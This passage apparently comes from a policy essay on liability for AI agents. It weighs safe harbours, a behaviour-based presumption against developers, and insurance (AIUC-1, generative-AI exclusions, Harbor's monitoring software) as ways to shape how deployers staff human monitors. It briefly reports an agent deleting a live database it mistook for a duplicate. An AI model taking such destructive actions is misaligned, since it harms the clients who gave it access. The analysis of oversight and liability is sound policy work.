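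The best argument for safe harbours is that companies can find out what they must do before an accident, instead of waiting for a jury to decide with hindsight, and would keep good records of compliance. But a general risk management standard does not specify how many actions a monitor can review, so a developer could document every step and still sell a product that nobody can supervise. Htin's criticism of laws that require only a person's presence also applies to a safe harbour that requires only documents. The presumption also applies to developers, so it would directly affect prompts and default thresholds but not how many monitors a deployer hires.

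Ramakrishnan proposes basing liability on the agent's behaviour instead of the developer's paperwork. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a person, or violates a clear expectation of safety, the claimant's case should reach the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then find for the claimant but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. Courts already infer defects from some obvious product failures.

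The doctrine would help claimants who cannot find an expert witness, since many people who understand these systems have worked for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. It would also give developers a reason to block theft and fraud by default and to keep records of their safety tests. It might not help the hosting firm's client, because an agent that deletes a live database after mistaking it for a duplicate is more like a careless employee than a criminal. The client would have to argue that any user expects an agent to check first. The doctrine would do little about a deployer's staffing or the pace of its agents, because it concerns how the developer built the model.

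### Insurance

An insurer can price differences in care that a court would struggle to measure. If it knew that a seventh monitor would prevent more than $88,000 of claims a year, it could cut the premium by more than the monitor's cost, and the company would hire the monitor. Htin describes insurers as applying the Hand formula through premiums. Insurers also see accidents at many companies, so they may notice patterns that a single deployer would miss. An insurer could offer lower premiums for complete logs, a tested threshold or slower agents. But if the premium is the same whatever the company does, insurance gives the company less reason to be careful.

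Insurers have improved safety before. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, cites electrical appliance testing and car crash tests as examples (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers third-party testing and human review (Cloud Security Alliance). A company that both sets the standard and sells the insurance gains customers by making certification easy, but it also pays when a certified agent causes a loss.

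Many insurers are instead considering whether to cover AI at all. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses because they did not mention AI. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions, one of which removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The definition of generative AI, quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes systems that create text or code, so the exclusion would probably apply to an agent that writes a deletion command.

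Insurers have little history on which to base prices, and one faulty system can produce thousands of claims at once. Cyber insurance may not cover these losses. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their policies instead of adding exclusions, but some may not cover a costly decision by an agent working as designed. Such a policy might not cover Grigorev's loss, because nobody attacked him and the agent used access he had given it.

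An uninsured deployer has more reason to be careful if it has assets to lose. If it has few, the people it harms may get no compensation. Some new insurers also provide monitoring software. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to watch a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. If that model succeeds, insurance could speed up the replacement of human monitors with software, though Harbor would pay for some of its software's mistakes.

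### Evidence so far

Most of these predictions come from theory. Cooter and Porat give no data on whether employers replace people with machines to avoid liability for lapses. Software now handles many approvals, including in Claude Code, but Anthropic said it made the change because users approve nearly everything, which might well have led to the same change under any liability rule.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber halved the crew in each test car and rarely checked on its operators, even though it could expect to be held liable for their negligence. This fits poorly with economic models of lapses, which generally predict that companies will take too much care because a small shortfall in care can make them liable for the whole loss.

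Some evidence suggests that liability affects how much of an activity companies undertake. Ramakrishnan cites an account in which American vaccine makers' research flourished after legislation shielded them from liability, though other causes may have contributed. He also cites studies finding that the harm a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters it more than the financial cost. If so, one widely reported case about an exhausted monitor could change staffing more than the size of the damages would suggest.

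Contracts may change oversight sooner than new liability rules do. Bauer expects that until the EU's oversight duties begin in late 2027, contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. A client could require a load cap or regular test results before it lets a deployer's agents access its data.

Insurance renewals could provide a more direct test. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that filings for AI exclusions are increasing, but nobody will know how widely insurers use them until policies start to renew. Because renewal dates differ, some deployers will lose cover months before others. Researchers could compare how many monitors the two groups employ, how fast their agents work and what logs they keep. The comparison would be fair only if insurers added the exclusion for every customer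 at renewal, not just those with the weakest oversight.
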